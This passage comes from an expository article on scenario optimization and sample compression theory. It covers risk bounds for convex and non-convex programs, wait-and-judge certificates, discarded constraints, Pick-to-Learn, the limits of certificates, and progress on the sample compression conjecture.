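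To find the risk with N constraints, we add up the contributions of all C(N, d) possible support sets:

Pr[risk > ε] = C(N, d) · ∫ (1 − α)^(N−d) · dα^(d−1) dα, integrated from ε to 1.

(The factor dα^(d−1) is the derivative of α^d.) Repeated integration by parts turns this into B(d − 1; N, ε).

The proof for general compression schemes uses the same C(N, d) sets, but bounds the contribution of each by (1 − ε)^(N−d). This treats the output built from d samples as if its risk were always just above ε, when the risk is almost always much higher. With d = 4, the risk is below 0.02 with probability 0.02⁴, or 0.00000016. For the same d, with N = 1000 and ε = 0.01, this cruder method bounds the failure probability by about 1.9 million, while the exact value is 0.0101.

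### Programs that are not fully supported

Campi and Garatti illustrate the difference with 1650 points in the plane. The narrowest strip around them, measured vertically, has three variables: the slope and height of its middle line, and its width. If the points have a density, three of them always determine the strip, so the program is fully supported. The strip misses more than 1% of the distribution with probability 0.00001, which is exact apart from rounding. The older formula gives an upper bound of 48.4 on the same probability, which is vacuous because it exceeds 1. The smallest disc around the points also has three variables, but sometimes two points at opposite ends of a diameter are enough to determine it, so for the disc 0.00001 is only an upper bound.

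The proof of the bound for programs like this one replaces the solution with a ball centred on it, which grows until it reaches the boundaries of d constraints. The ball's risk is the probability that a new constraint cuts into it, which is at least the risk of the solution. If d constraints always determine the ball, the exact formula applies to it and is therefore an upper bound for the original solution.

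Degenerate programs need another step, which the paper calls "heating". It shifts every constraint by a small random amount, so that coincidences have probability zero and d constraints do determine the ball. As the shifts shrink to zero, the solution of the heated program approaches that of the original program, and the bound also holds for the original program. The 2008 bound therefore does not require convex programs to be non-degenerate, but it does assume that every sampled program has a solution and that its feasible set has a non-empty interior. The rectangle satisfies both assumptions.

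Calafiore objects that this assumption excludes important cases, such as linear programs with Gaussian uncertainty, where some samples leave no feasible design. The 2008 paper also states a version for programs that may have no solution, but Calafiore says it appears to be incorrect and gives a counterexample. His theory covers infeasible programs, which can have d + 1 support constraints.

The smallest-rectangle program is fully supported for an interval on the line, which makes the bound exact. Margellos and colleagues describe it as fully supported in any number of dimensions, but in the plane a single point can be both the leftmost and the lowest. For 1000 points spread uniformly over a square, the probability that some point is extreme in two directions is only about 0.004, so the bound of 0.010 is almost exact. If all the points lie on a rising diagonal line, two of them determine the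 rectangle, and the bound with d = 2 would be 0.0066. A user who doesn't know about the line can claim this smaller value only with a theory that uses the number of support constraints observed after solving.

### A noise compensator

Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, apply the bound to a system that random noise disturbs at every time step. Its output y follows

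y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t) + c₁w(t) + c₂w(t−1),

where w is the noise, which the engineer can measure, and u is the control input. The compensator sets u(t) = k₁w(t) + k₂w(t−1), and the task is to choose k₁ and k₂ so that the long-run variance of y is small. If the engineer knew a, b, c₁ and c₂, then k₁ = −c₁/b and k₂ = −c₂/b would cancel the noise completely. But all four depend, through complicated formulas, on two unknown numbers θ₁ and θ₂ between −1/3 and 1/3.

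The scenario program has three variables, k₁, k₂ and an upper bound h on the variance. It minimises h subject to the variance being at most h for each of N sampled systems. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the authors use the formula

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d),

which gives 5,206 samples. Solving B(2; N, 0.01) = 10⁻¹⁰ numerically lowers this to about 2,900, so the simple formula asks for nearly twice as many as necessary. The failure probability appears only inside a logarithm, which is why 10⁻¹⁰ is affordable here. Under the 2005 guarantee the same δ would have required trillions of samples.

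The solution was k₁ = −0.50, k₂ = −0.53 and h = 1.16. With probability at least 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, the variance is therefore at most 1.16 for at least 99% of possible systems. The compensator designed for θ₁ = θ₂ = 0 has k₁ = −0.2 and k₂ = −0.5. It removes the noise completely from that system, where the robust design leaves a variance of about 0.12. At θ₁ = −0.21 and θ₂ = −0.32, however, it leaves a variance of about 2.1, compared with 0.09 for the robust design.

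The "1%" refers to the uniform distribution on the square of possible θ values, from which the samples were drawn. Nothing in the problem implies that real systems are distributed this way. Calafiore and Campi accept that P sometimes expresses only the importance the designer gives to different cases. The guarantee is still correct for P, but it is a prediction about future systems only if they also come from P.

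### The VC route

Alamo, Tempo and Camacho took a different approach in 2009, basing the number of scenarios on the VC dimension of the constraints. Margellos and colleagues give the bound behind this approach. If the classifiers that the decisions induce have VC dimension v, and N ≥ 8/ε, then the probability that *any* decision satisfies all N samples and still has risk above ε is at most

2 · Σ C(2N, i) · 2^(−εN/2), summed over i = 0, 1, …, v.

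For rectangles, v = 4. With ε = δ = 0.01, this requires about 12,280 points, compared with 1,001 from the 2008 bound and 33,100 from the general VC formula of Blumer and colleagues.

In return, the VC bound does not require convexity and covers every decision that satisfies the sampled constraints, including one that a solver reached by stopping early. This is useful when the program is too hard to solve to optimality. The extra coverage does not help for rectangles, because any rectangle that contains all the points also contains the smallest such rectangle and therefore has no higher risk.

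Calafiore and Campi avoided VC theory for two reasons. First, it requires an upper bound on the VC dimension for each new type of constraint. This bound is often difficult to find and may be loose, whereas the number of variables in a program is easy to count. Second, the VC dimension may be infinite even for convex constraints, as Berger and Jungers confirm with a two-variable program.

### Compression learning and cascaded problems

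The 2006 formula agrees with the one for compression schemes because a scenario program is a case of compression learning. Margellos and colleagues made this explicit by showing that at most d samples determine the decision and deriving the 2006 bound directly from Littlestone and Warmuth's theorem. They also recover the exact 2008 formula for the case where exactly one set of d samples generates a decision that satisfies all N constraints.

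On this view, the guarantee depends on the samples that determine the decision, so the decision can come from a harder problem. In one method they analyse, the engineer finds the smallest box around the sampled values of the uncertain quantities, then looks for a design that is safe for every value in the box. With two uncertain quantities, the box is the rectangle of the running example, and for N = 1000 any such design has a risk of at most 0.010, with 99% confidence, even if it has hundreds of variables and the constraints are not convex in them. The drawback is that the box may contain many combinations of values that never occur, and the design has to be safe for those too.

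Their new result concerns *cascaded* problems, where the solution of one scenario program is an input to the next and both use the same samples. If d₁ samples determine the first solution and d₂ more determine the second once the first is known, then d = d₁ + d₂ samples determine both. The probability that either solution violates a new constraint exceeds ε with probability at most C(N, d)(1 − ε)^(N−d).

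For example, we could find the smallest rectangle around 1000 points and then the smallest circle with the same centre that contains them all. Four points determine the rectangle, and the point farthest from its centre determines the circle. With d = 5 and δ = 0.01, the probability that a new point falls outside the rectangle or the circle is at most 0.034.

Merging the two programs into one and applying the 2008 bound does not always work. The second program can depend on the first solution in any way, so the merged program may not be convex. Even when it is convex, its solution may differ from the cascade's. Cascades arise, for example, in methods that fix half of the variables, optimise the other half, and then swap, for a number of rounds chosen in advance.

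Margellos and colleagues could not extend the sharper formula to cascades, because the set of d samples need not be unique. In the example, the point farthest from the centre may already be one of the four on the sides, and then any other point could serve as the fifth.

### Bounds without non-degeneracy

Berger removes the need for uniqueness. His theorem applies to any consistent and stable algorithm that ignores the order of its samples and has a compression map of size d. For such an algorithm,

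Pr[risk > ε] ≤ C(N, d) · min (1 − ε)^(N−m) / C(m, d), where the minimum is over m = d, …, N.

For m = d this is the 2006 bound, so any improvement comes from the other values of m.

The proof is a simpler form of Paccagnan and Tirlea's counting argument, with a single value of m. If a tie-breaking rule makes the selected set unique, κ selects a given set of d positions from m samples with probability 1/C(m, d). If the output has risk above ε, the remaining N − m samples all fit it with probability at most (1 − ε)^(N−m). Multiplying these two probabilities and summing over all C(N, d) sets gives the bound. The older proof is the case m = d, where the first probability is 1 and so doesn't tighten the bound.

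Berger plots the bounds for N = 500 and δ = 0.05 over a range of sizes. At d = 10, his formulas give these values:

| Bound | Risk at d = 10 | Conditions beyond consistency |
|---|---|---|
| C(N, d)(1 − ε)^(N−d) | 0.097 | A compression scheme of size d |
| Bound derived from a 2021 result of Garatti and Campi | 0.043 | Stability |
| Berger | 0.039 | Stability |
| B(d − 1; N, ε) | 0.031 | Convexity with an interior, or non-degeneracy |

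The new bound closes most of the gap between the first and last rows. For the rectangle with N = 1000 and δ = 0.01, it gives 0.0134, the value obtained by assigning all of δ to the single sample size m = 298.

Berger's bound is useful for algorithms that are stable but not convex, such as cascades. A cascade is stable because a new sample that satisfies both programs changes neither solution. For the rectangle followed by the circle, Berger's formula with d = 5 lowers the bound from 0.034 to 0.015. For an ordinary convex program, the 2008 bound is lower than Berger's and doesn't require non-degeneracy either.

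### Discarding constraints on purpose

A few extreme samples can make the solution's objective value much worse. The engineer may therefore prefer to discard r of the N constraints and solve the program with the rest. This improves the objective value but raises the risk, so the engineer needs to know the size of both changes.

Removing constraints after looking at the data is another way of fitting the data, so the guarantee has to account for it. Campi and Garatti's bound from 2011, as Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2020), in *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints*, restate it, is

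Pr[risk > ε] ≤ C(r + d − 1, r) · B(r + d − 1; N, ε).

The engineer may use any removal rule, as long as the final solution violates all the discarded constraints. Trying the removal of every possible set of r constraints gives the lowest objective value but quickly requires too much computation. A greedy rule removes one constraint at a time, each time the one whose removal lowers the objective value the most.

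The factor C(r + d − 1, r) appears because the bound allows this freedom. Romao and colleagues show that a fixed removal rule can avoid the factor. Their rule solves the program, discards a batch of d constraints that includes all the active ones, and solves again, until it has discarded r constraints in total. For non-degenerate convex programs the bound is then B(r + d − 1; N, ε), which is exact for some programs.

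One of their examples is the smallest interval around N points drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each round discards the lowest and the highest remaining point. The N points divide the range into N + 1 gaps, and after r points are discarded, the region outside the interval consists of r + 2 gaps, half of them at each end. By symmetry, any r + 2 gaps have the same distribution of total length, so we can consider the top r + 2 instead. Their total length exceeds ε exactly when at most r + 1 points fall between 1 − ε and 1. This has probability B(r + 1; N, ε), which is the new bound for d = 2. The 2011 bound is r + 1 times as large.

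For the rectangle, suppose we discard the four points on the sides three times, 12 points in all, and fill up a batch by a fixed rule if one point touches two sides. With N = 1000 and δ = 0.01, the available bounds are:

| Bound | Risk | Conditions on the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Berger | 0.081 | None |
| Margellos and colleagues | 0.057 | None |
| Campi and Garatti, 2011 | 0.037 | The solution violates every discarded point; non-degeneracy |
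| Preferent compression that keeps the 12 discarded points and the final four | 0.031 | Points that are not kept do not affect the selection |
| Romao and colleagues | 0.027 | Batches of four; non-degeneracy |

The first row comes from multiplying Berger's bound for N − r samples by C(N, r), the number of ways to choose the discarded constraints. This factor makes the bound much looser when r is large. Berger finds that the result improves on the bound of Margellos and colleagues, C(N, d) · B(r; N − d, ε), only when d is roughly larger than r, which is not the case here (d = 4, r = 12).

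The batch rule has the lowest bound but does not let the engineer choose which constraints to discard. Removing one point from each side might barely shrink the rectangle, even if removing four from the left would halve its width. A greedy rule could find those four points, but its bound is weaker. The batch rule also restricts r to multiples of d, so an engineer who discards any constraints from a 50-variable program must discard at least 50.

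## Guarantees computed after solving: non-convex problems and arbitrary learners

Counting variables gives a good bound for the smallest rectangle, which has four variables, but a poor one for large programs. Suppose an investor divides money among 500 assets to minimise the worst loss over 1000 past periods. This is a convex program with about 500 variables. For δ = 0.01, the 2008 bound on the probability that a new period brings a bigger loss is about 0.54, which is useless. The bound is this large because it allows for one support constraint per variable, although a few bad periods may have determined the portfolio. In non-convex programs, the number of variables doesn't limit the number of support constraints. In both cases the user can solve the program and then count the samples that determined the solution.

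### Wait and judge

Campi and Garatti (2016), in *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization*, replaced the fixed tolerance ε with a function ε(k), where k is the number of support constraints. The user solves the program with all N samples, counts the support constraints, and claims that the risk is at most ε(k). For non-degenerate programs, this claim is false with probability at most δ, whatever the distribution. Counting takes little computation when the program is convex, because only active constraints can be support constraints. The user only has to remove each active constraint in turn and check whether the solution changes.

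The function is essentially the curve ε(k, N, δ) for preferent compression. Wait-and-judge came first, and the 2023 theorem extended its curve from support constraints to any preferent selection. The 2016 equation averages over one more sample size, but *Non-convex scenario optimization* (Garatti and Campi, 2024) points out that the newer equation is also valid here.

Campi and Garatti's main example is the smallest sphere around 1000 points in a space of 100 dimensions. The program has 101 variables, one for the radius and the rest for the centre. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the 2008 bound on the risk is 15.17%. In their simulation, 28 points lay on the surface of the sphere, which gives a bound of ε(28) = 6.71%. They drew the points from a Gaussian distribution, so they could also compute the true risk, 3.67%. In 500 repetitions, k was always between 20 and 43. The risk never exceeded the bound and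 was on average 0.44 times the bound.

No bound that holds for every program with 101 variables can be much lower than 6.71% at k = 28. Adding 73 dummy variables to a fully supported program with 28 variables gives a program with 101 variables but still only 28 support constraints, and the exact formula for 28 variables gives 5.97%. Learning the number of support constraints only from the solution therefore gives nearly as good a bound as knowing it from the start.

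For the rectangle, computing the guarantee after solving does not improve it, because the problem has only four variables. Even when all 1000 points lie on a rising diagonal line, so that k = 2, the curve gives 0.011 for δ = 0.01. That is slightly more than the 0.010 that follows from having four variables, and well above the 0.0066 for a user who knew about the line in advance.

Some gap of this kind is unavoidable, as Campi and Garatti show with a program in two variables. It looks for the lowest point in the plane that lies on or above every sampled curve. Each curve is V-shaped with probability p and U-shaped otherwise. The Vs have their tips at the same height, and the Us are nested below them. If the sample contains two or more Vs, two of them determine the solution. If it contains one V or none, a single curve determines the solution, which then lies below all the other Vs and so has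 a risk of at least p. A single support constraint therefore appears with probability

(1 − p)^N + Np(1 − p)^(N−1).

If p is just above the claimed bound, the claim is false every time this happens. To keep the probability of a false claim at or below 0.01 for N = 1000, the bound at k = 1 has to be at least 0.0066, whereas the bound is 0.0046 for a program with only one variable. The guarantee is therefore slightly weaker for a complex problem that turns out to have a simple solution than for a simple problem.

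The failure probability δ applies to the whole procedure, before the user sees k. It does not bound the probability of failure given a particular value of k. In the same example, with p = 0.05 and N = 1000, the claim made when k = 1 is always false, but the guarantee still holds because k = 1 occurs with a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻²¹.

Another drawback is that the user can't work out in advance how many samples to collect. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) therefore uses an algorithm that finds a sufficient number by drawing fresh scenarios, solving the program and counting the support constraints. Each attempt gives a guarantee that can fail, so someone who plans up to M attempts can run each with failure probability δ/M.

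### Non-convex programs

Finding the smallest whole number that no sample excludes is a non-convex program with one variable. If the samples exclude 4, 0, 1, 7, 1 and 2, the solution is 3. Removing the sample that excludes 0 lowers the solution to 0, so this sample is a support constraint, even though the number it excludes is far from the solution. Neither of the samples that exclude 1 is a support constraint, because removing one leaves the other in place. But the solution depends on having one of them, because with only the support constraints, which exclude 0 and 2, it would be 1.

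The program is therefore degenerate. Degeneracy in a convex program requires an unusual number of constraints to meet at the solution, but Garatti and Campi consider it almost the norm in non-convex programs.

Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018), in *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making*, avoid the problem by counting something else. A *support subsample* is any subsample from which the algorithm gives the same output as from all N samples. A rule that finds one is a compression map without a size limit. They propose a greedy search:

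1. Run the algorithm on all N samples and record the output.
2. Go through the samples in order. Leave out the current one and rerun the algorithm on the rest. If the output is still the same, discard the sample for good. Otherwise put it back.
3. Count the samples that are left.

In the example above, this leaves three samples, which exclude 0, 1 and 2.

The search may miss the smallest support subsample. Suppose the samples are whole numbers and the output is their least common multiple. If the numbers are 30, 6, 10 and 15, in that order, the search discards 30 because the other three have the same least common multiple. It then discards 6 and stops with 10 and 15, although 30 alone would have been enough.

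Finding the smallest subsample can mean trying every subset. *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* (2025) criticises wait-and-judge for this cost, which typically grows exponentially with N. But the guarantee doesn't require the smallest subsample. Campi and colleagues prove it for any rule that finds a support subsample, with

ε(k) = 1 − [δ / (N · C(N, k))]^(1/(N−k)) for k < N,

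and ε(N) = 1. This is the general compression bound with the failure probability divided equally among N possible sizes. A longer subsample gives a higher bound, but still a valid one.

The greedy search solves the program up to N more times. For convex programs, the toolbox *Scen-Opt* (2026) reduces this work by keeping all violated constraints and searching only among the active ones. If the program is degenerate, the toolbox's count may be too high, which is safe. In non-convex programs, inactive constraints can also belong to a support subsample. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) notes that the user may then have to remove scenarios one by one and solve a hard program each time. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) proposes a way to find useful compression sets without so much computation.

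Campi and colleagues test their theory on a control problem in which eight successive inputs, each a whole number between −5 and 5, must bring a system with two state variables as close as possible to the origin. The matrix that governs the system is uncertain, and 1000 sampled matrices serve as scenarios. A known result for programs with integer variables shows that the smallest support subsample here has at most 511 scenarios, which is too many for a meaningful guarantee. The greedy search left only three scenarios. So with δ = 10⁻⁶, the probability that a new system ends up farther from the origin than the worst of the 1000 is at most 3.9%. In 100 repetitions with new samples, the search always left between three and seven scenarios, and seven gives a bound of 5.9%.

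Garatti and Campi lower these bounds by using stability. Non-convex programs, like convex ones, are stable if the solver always finds the true optimum and breaks ties by a fixed rule. Garatti and Campi prove that the wait-and-judge curve then holds without a non-degeneracy assumption. For three scenarios out of 1000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 2.5% instead of 3.9%. The 2018 bound remains useful for numerical methods that may stop at a suboptimal solution, since these need not be stable.

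The newer theorem also covers programs that sometimes have no solution, the case that Calafiore found missing from the 2008 theory. It limits the probability that a solution exists and has a risk above the bound.

Counting afterwards also avoids a difficulty with Valiant's urn, where the number of draws needed depended on the number of types of marble. Campi and colleagues drew 1000 symbols from a long list and saw 11 different ones. The output is the set of symbols seen, so one draw of each is a support subsample. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the unseen symbols have a total probability of at most 7.7%, however many there are. Because this algorithm is stable, the newer curve lowers the bound to 4.0%. If every draw produces a new symbol, k = N and the bound is 1.

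The 2008 bound may not apply to a non-convex program, even when a few samples are known to be enough to determine the solution. Garatti and Campi construct a program in which two samples are always enough. Each constraint belongs to one of two families with equal probability. Two constraints from the same family have only one decision in common, and it satisfies every possible constraint. Two constraints from different families lead to an optimum that violates all other constraints. With N = 2, the risk therefore equals 1 with probability 1/2, whereas the 2008 formula for d = 2 would limit the probability of a risk above 0.9 to at most 0.19.

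### Soft constraints

A decision that has to satisfy every scenario may be expensive. With soft constraints, the user pays a penalty for violations instead:

minimise c(x) + ρ(ξ₁ + … + ξ_N)

subject to f(x, z_i) ≤ ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, N.

Here x satisfies the constraint z if f(x, z) ≤ 0, and ξ_i measures how much x violates the i-th scenario. A larger ρ increases the penalty on violations. The soft support vector machine is a program of this form.

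The fraction of violated scenarios tends to underestimate the risk, because the optimisation favours decisions that violate few of the sampled scenarios. Garatti and Campi (2023), in *Scenario optimization with constraint relaxation in a non-convex setup*, count all the violated scenarios, plus enough of the others that solving the program with only the counted scenarios gives x again. This total is the observed complexity k, and it goes into the same curve ε(k, N, δ), even if c and f are not convex. A greedy search for k needs to test only the scenarios that x satisfies.

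The violated scenarios belong in the count because the proof requires the output to change whenever a new sample violates it. The penalty for one more violation may be too small to change x, so Garatti and Campi define the output as x together with the number of violated scenarios. A new violation always changes this pair, and recovering the number requires keeping every violated scenario.

The method is applied to a variant of the control problem with five inputs between −10 and 10, N = 1000 and δ = 10⁻⁷. The decision variables are the inputs and a distance h from the origin, and a scenario counts as violated if the system ends farther than h from the origin.

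| Penalty ρ | Distance h | Violated scenarios | k | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 99 | 148 | 22.4% |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 19 | 27 | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 9 | 17 | 5.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 1 | 10 | 4.2% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0 | 7 | 3.6% |

Garatti and Campi lean towards ρ = 0.1. Compared with ρ = 1, it reduces h by two fifths and raises the bound by less than two percentage points. They also bound the probability of exceeding distances smaller than h, and these bounds show that ρ = 0.1 leaves more systems close to the origin than the two larger penalties do. Because the choice is among five settings, any of whose bounds might be false, the confidence that all five hold together is at least 1 − 5δ. A smaller δ can offset this loss of confidence without raising the bounds much, since ε(k, N, δ) rises only slowly as δ shrinks.

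The user can tune a regularised program in the same way. Regularisation adds a penalty for moving away from a default decision x₀. If the penalty is very large and x₀ satisfies the sampled constraints with a margin, the solution stays close to x₀ with or without the samples, and k = 0. With no penalty and many variables, many samples usually help to determine the solution. Garatti and Campi expect k to fall as the penalty grows, though not always steadily. This gives a quantitative reason why regularisation helps algorithms to generalise.

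### Pick-to-Learn

For a neural network trained in the usual way, tuning a penalty is not enough. Almost every training example moves the weights a little, so leaving one out changes the output and k is close to N. Dario Paccagnan, Marco Campi and Simone Garatti introduced *Pick-to-Learn* (P2L) in 2023 to solve this problem. Until recently, according to *Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning* (2025), deep neural networks had no compression scheme at all. P2L leaves the learner as it is but controls which samples it trains on:

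1. Start with an initial model that doesn't depend on the data, and with an empty training set T.
2. Evaluate the current model on every sample outside T.
3. If the error on each of them is acceptable, stop.
4. Otherwise add the sample with the largest error to T, retrain the model on T, and go back to step 2.

*Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) gives the general form of the stopping rule, in which the algorithm stops when no sample outside T has an error above a threshold ω. For classifiers, the error is often the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) sets the threshold at −ln 0.5. Below this value, the correct label has a probability of more than one half, so the model predicts it.

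P2L makes any learner preferent. Let T be the final training set that P2L selects from S, and let V be any set between T and S. When we run P2L on V, it starts from the same initial model as on S. The first sample it picked from S is in T, so it is also in V. That sample had the largest error in S, so it also has the largest error in V, and P2L picks it again and trains the same model as before. The same argument applies to every later pick. Once P2L has picked all of T, the errors on the rest of S are acceptable, so those on the rest of V are too, and P2L stops with the same set T.

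The bound for preferent compression therefore applies. If the error exceeds the threshold whenever the model fails, the final model does not fail on any sample outside T, so k is the size of T.

This argument holds for any learner whose training is reproducible. The user must fix the initial weights, the random seed and the rule for breaking ties without looking at the data. Each round may start from the previous round's weights, because running P2L on T repeats all the rounds in the same order.

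For N = 1000 and δ = 0.01, the bound on the risk is 0.025 if P2L keeps 10 samples, 0.078 if it keeps 50, and 0.137 if it keeps 100. Each is less than half the bound for a general scheme of the same size.

The preferent bound holds even for models that make errors outside T, because the observed complexity k includes those errors. *Sample Compression Unleashed* describes the bound as valid only for models that make no such errors. A user can therefore stop P2L after a number of rounds chosen in advance and count the remaining errors. This helps when some labels are wrong, since P2L would otherwise keep picking mislabelled samples.

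P2L's main drawback is the computation it requires. To keep k samples, it has to train k models and evaluate each on all the samples outside T. If it keeps 1000 out of 60,000 samples and each round passes through T only once, the training adds up to about 500,000 samples, or just over eight passes through the full data. The evaluations add almost 1000 passes, though evaluating a sample takes less computation than training on it. Picking several of the worst samples at a time reduces the number of rounds, and the selection is still preferent. But T may then include samples that the model would have classified correctly after training on the others.

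The simplest alternative is to hold out a test set. If a user sets aside 200 of the 1000 samples and the model makes no errors on them, its risk is at most 0.023 for δ = 0.01. P2L gives a better bound only if it keeps eight samples or fewer. If it keeps 50, its bound matches that from a test set of 200 with seven errors. P2L's final model has also learned only from T, while the other model could learn from 800 samples. P2L is therefore most useful when a few samples are enough to learn the task, or when data are so scarce that setting some aside would noticeably harm the model.

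PAC-Bayes bounds also make a test set unnecessary. They apply to a model drawn at random from a distribution that training has adjusted, and they loosen as this distribution moves away from one fixed beforehand. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) uses them to work towards *self-certified* learning, in which the same data are used to train a model and to bound its risk. It tests whether networks that learn from all the data in this way do better than standard networks with test-set bounds, and argues that a certificate is informative only if it is close to the error rate on a test set. A PAC-Bayes bound can be tight even when every sample has influenced the weights, if the distribution has moved little. Compression suits models whose weights may move a long way but are determined by a few samples.

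Researchers have since used P2L for other models. Paccagnan and Tirlea mention Gaussian processes, which estimate the uncertainty of each prediction, and control policies learned from data. *Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning* extends the approach to networks that learn a series of tasks. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* adapts it to active learning, where the algorithm chooses which samples to label and so can't calculate the error on all of them. The adapted method ranks the samples by a calibrated estimate of the error instead, and derives its guarantee from the calibration.

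### Limits of the certificates

The certified bound holds for every distribution in the sense that, whichever distribution generates the samples, the probability of drawing misleading samples, for which the risk exceeds the bound, is at most δ. Garatti and Campi use this to answer an objection they raise themselves, that for any set of samples one can invent a distribution that could have produced them and under which the risk exceeds the bound. They reply that the limit of δ applies to the invented distribution too. A user can't rule out that a particular data set is misleading, but one who applies the method to many independent data sets will seldom be misled.

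That answer is valid only if the samples are independent. Suppose the 1000 samples are video frames from ten recordings, and the frames within each recording are almost identical. P2L might keep one frame from each recording and stop, because the model classifies all the other frames correctly. The formula for k = 10 and N = 1000 gives a bound of 0.025. But only the ten recordings are independent samples, and P2L has used all of them. The correct calculation uses k = N = 10, which gives a bound of 1.

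The certificate also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the samples. If the probability of every event changes by at most τ, the risk rises by at most τ, but the original data can't show how large τ will be. Sometimes using the output causes the change, as when a bank adopts a fraud filter and fraudsters look for transactions that it lets through.

Even without any change, a classifier with a certified risk of 0.025 may fail on every member of a group that makes up 2% of the population, because the risk is an average over all cases. To rule this out, the user needs a separate guarantee for the group, but a sample of 1000 contains only about 20 of its members. Even if the user reserved all 20 for testing and the classifier made no errors on them, the bound on its risk within the group would still be 0.21 for δ = 0.01.

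## Does every learnable class of classifiers have a compression scheme?

A small compression scheme guarantees low risk, so every concept class with a scheme of bounded size is PAC learnable. In 1986 Littlestone and Warmuth asked whether the converse holds. Since a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite, the question is whether every class of finite VC dimension has a scheme with a bounded number of kept examples and bounded side information. Here a scheme is for a class rather than a particular learner, and it only has to recover the labels of a realisable sample.

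Floyd and Warmuth asked in 1995 whether a scheme of size O(d), meaning at most a constant times d, always exists. The claim that it does became known as the *sample compression conjecture*, and Warmuth later offered $600 for a solution. If the conjecture is true, d governs both the number of examples needed to represent a sample and the number needed to learn. Every class of finite VC dimension is now known to have a bounded scheme, which answers the 1986 question. The conjecture is still open, but a proof from November 2026 gives schemes within a factor of about d of the conjectured size.

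### Small schemes for particular classes

A finite class C has a scheme of size log₂|C|, which Floyd and Warmuth derive from the Halving algorithm. κ starts with no examples and takes a majority vote among all concepts in C that agree with the examples kept so far. If the vote mislabels a sample point, κ keeps that point with its label, which eliminates at least half of the remaining concepts. The true concept always remains, so the vote labels the whole sample correctly after κ has kept at most log₂|C| examples. ρ takes the same vote using the kept examples.

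Infinite classes need a different method. The intersection of two rectangles is a rectangle or empty, so there is always a smallest rectangle containing the points labelled 1. This gives rectangles a compression scheme of size 4. The same method works for every class closed under intersection, and Floyd and Warmuth cite a proof that it never has to keep more than d points.

Floyd and Warmuth themselves solved the case of *maximum* classes. On n points, a class of VC dimension d can produce at most

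C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

labellings, a bound known as the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma. A class is maximum if it reaches this bound on every finite set of points. Intervals on the line are an example with d = 2. An interval can contain none of the n points, one of them, or a run with two different end points, which makes 1 + n + C(n, 2) labellings. Every maximum class has a scheme of size d, and if the class is large enough, no smaller scheme exists.

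*Labeled compression schemes for extremal classes* extends this result to a wider family. A class never has more labellings than shattered sets, and it is *extremal* if the two numbers are equal. On two points, the class with labellings 00 and 01 is extremal because it shatters two sets, the empty set and the second point. It is not a maximum class, since a maximum class of VC dimension 1 on two points has three labellings. The class with labellings 00 and 11 is not extremal, because it has two labellings but shatters three sets.

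Bourneuf, Hodor and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Compression Schemes for Balls in Structurally Sparse Graphs*, study the special case of networks in which each concept is a ball, the set of nodes within some distance of a centre. For networks of treewidth t, a measure of how far a network is from being a tree, they construct schemes of size O(t log t). These schemes return hypotheses that are also balls, whereas the general constructions below may return a hypothesis outside the class.

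Counting gives lower bounds on how many examples a scheme must keep. A class of VC dimension d produces all 2^d labellings of some d points, and a scheme without side information needs a different kept set for each. For d = 10 there are 1,024 labellings but only 201 ways to keep at most two labelled points, so the scheme must keep at least three. The same argument shows that any such class needs at least d/5 examples. Some classes need d examples, such as the class of all sets of at most d whole numbers. For this class, the number of labellings of N points grows like N^d, while the number of ways to keep k examples grows like N^k. A fixed number of extra bits multiplies the second count only by a constant, so it cannot make up for keeping fewer than d examples.

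### A majority vote that does not grow with the sample

The first schemes for arbitrary classes kept O(d log N) examples from a sample of size N, plus some side information. Yoav Freund, and independently David Helmbold and Warmuth, obtained them from *boosting*, a way to combine many mediocre hypotheses into an accurate one. Each round of boosting builds a hypothesis from O(d) examples, chosen with more weight on those that earlier hypotheses got wrong. After about log N rounds, the majority vote is wrong on less than a fraction 1/N of the sample, which means it is wrong on none of it. The number of examples kept grows slowly enough with N for the compression theorem to give a PAC guarantee, but because it still depends on N, these schemes do not settle the 1986 question.

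Moran and Yehudayoff removed the dependence on N in *Sample compression schemes for VC classes*. Their argument begins with an ordinary learner for the class. Because the class is PAC learnable, for any probability distribution on the sample points, some set of O(d) of these points leads the learner to a hypothesis that is right with probability at least 2/3 under that distribution. The hypothesis depends on the distribution.

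The next step uses a game in which one player picks a sample point and the other picks a hypothesis that the learner can build from O(d) sample points. The second player wins if the hypothesis labels the point correctly. We have just seen that, however the first player randomises, the second has a reply that wins with probability at least 2/3. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, there is then a single probability distribution over these hypotheses that gives at least 2/3 of its weight, at every sample point, to hypotheses that label the point correctly.

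This mixture may involve a huge number of hypotheses, so the last step replaces it with a short list. About log N hypotheses drawn at random from the mixture are enough for their majority vote to be right at all N points, which gives the boosting result again. The log N comes from adding up N separate probabilities of failure. Moran and Yehudayoff avoid this sum by treating each sample point as a classifier of hypotheses, which sorts them into those that label it 1 and those that label it 0. These classifiers form the *dual class*, whose VC dimension we write as d*. A theorem that goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis then provides a list of O(d*) hypotheses that matches the mixture to within 1/8 at every point. Since 2/3 − 1/8 is greater than 1/2, the list's majority vote is right at every sample point.

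κ keeps the O(d) points behind each hypothesis on the list, which makes k = O(d·d*) points, and uses about k log k bits to record which points belong together. For half-spaces in r dimensions both VC dimensions are about r, so the total size is O(r² log r).

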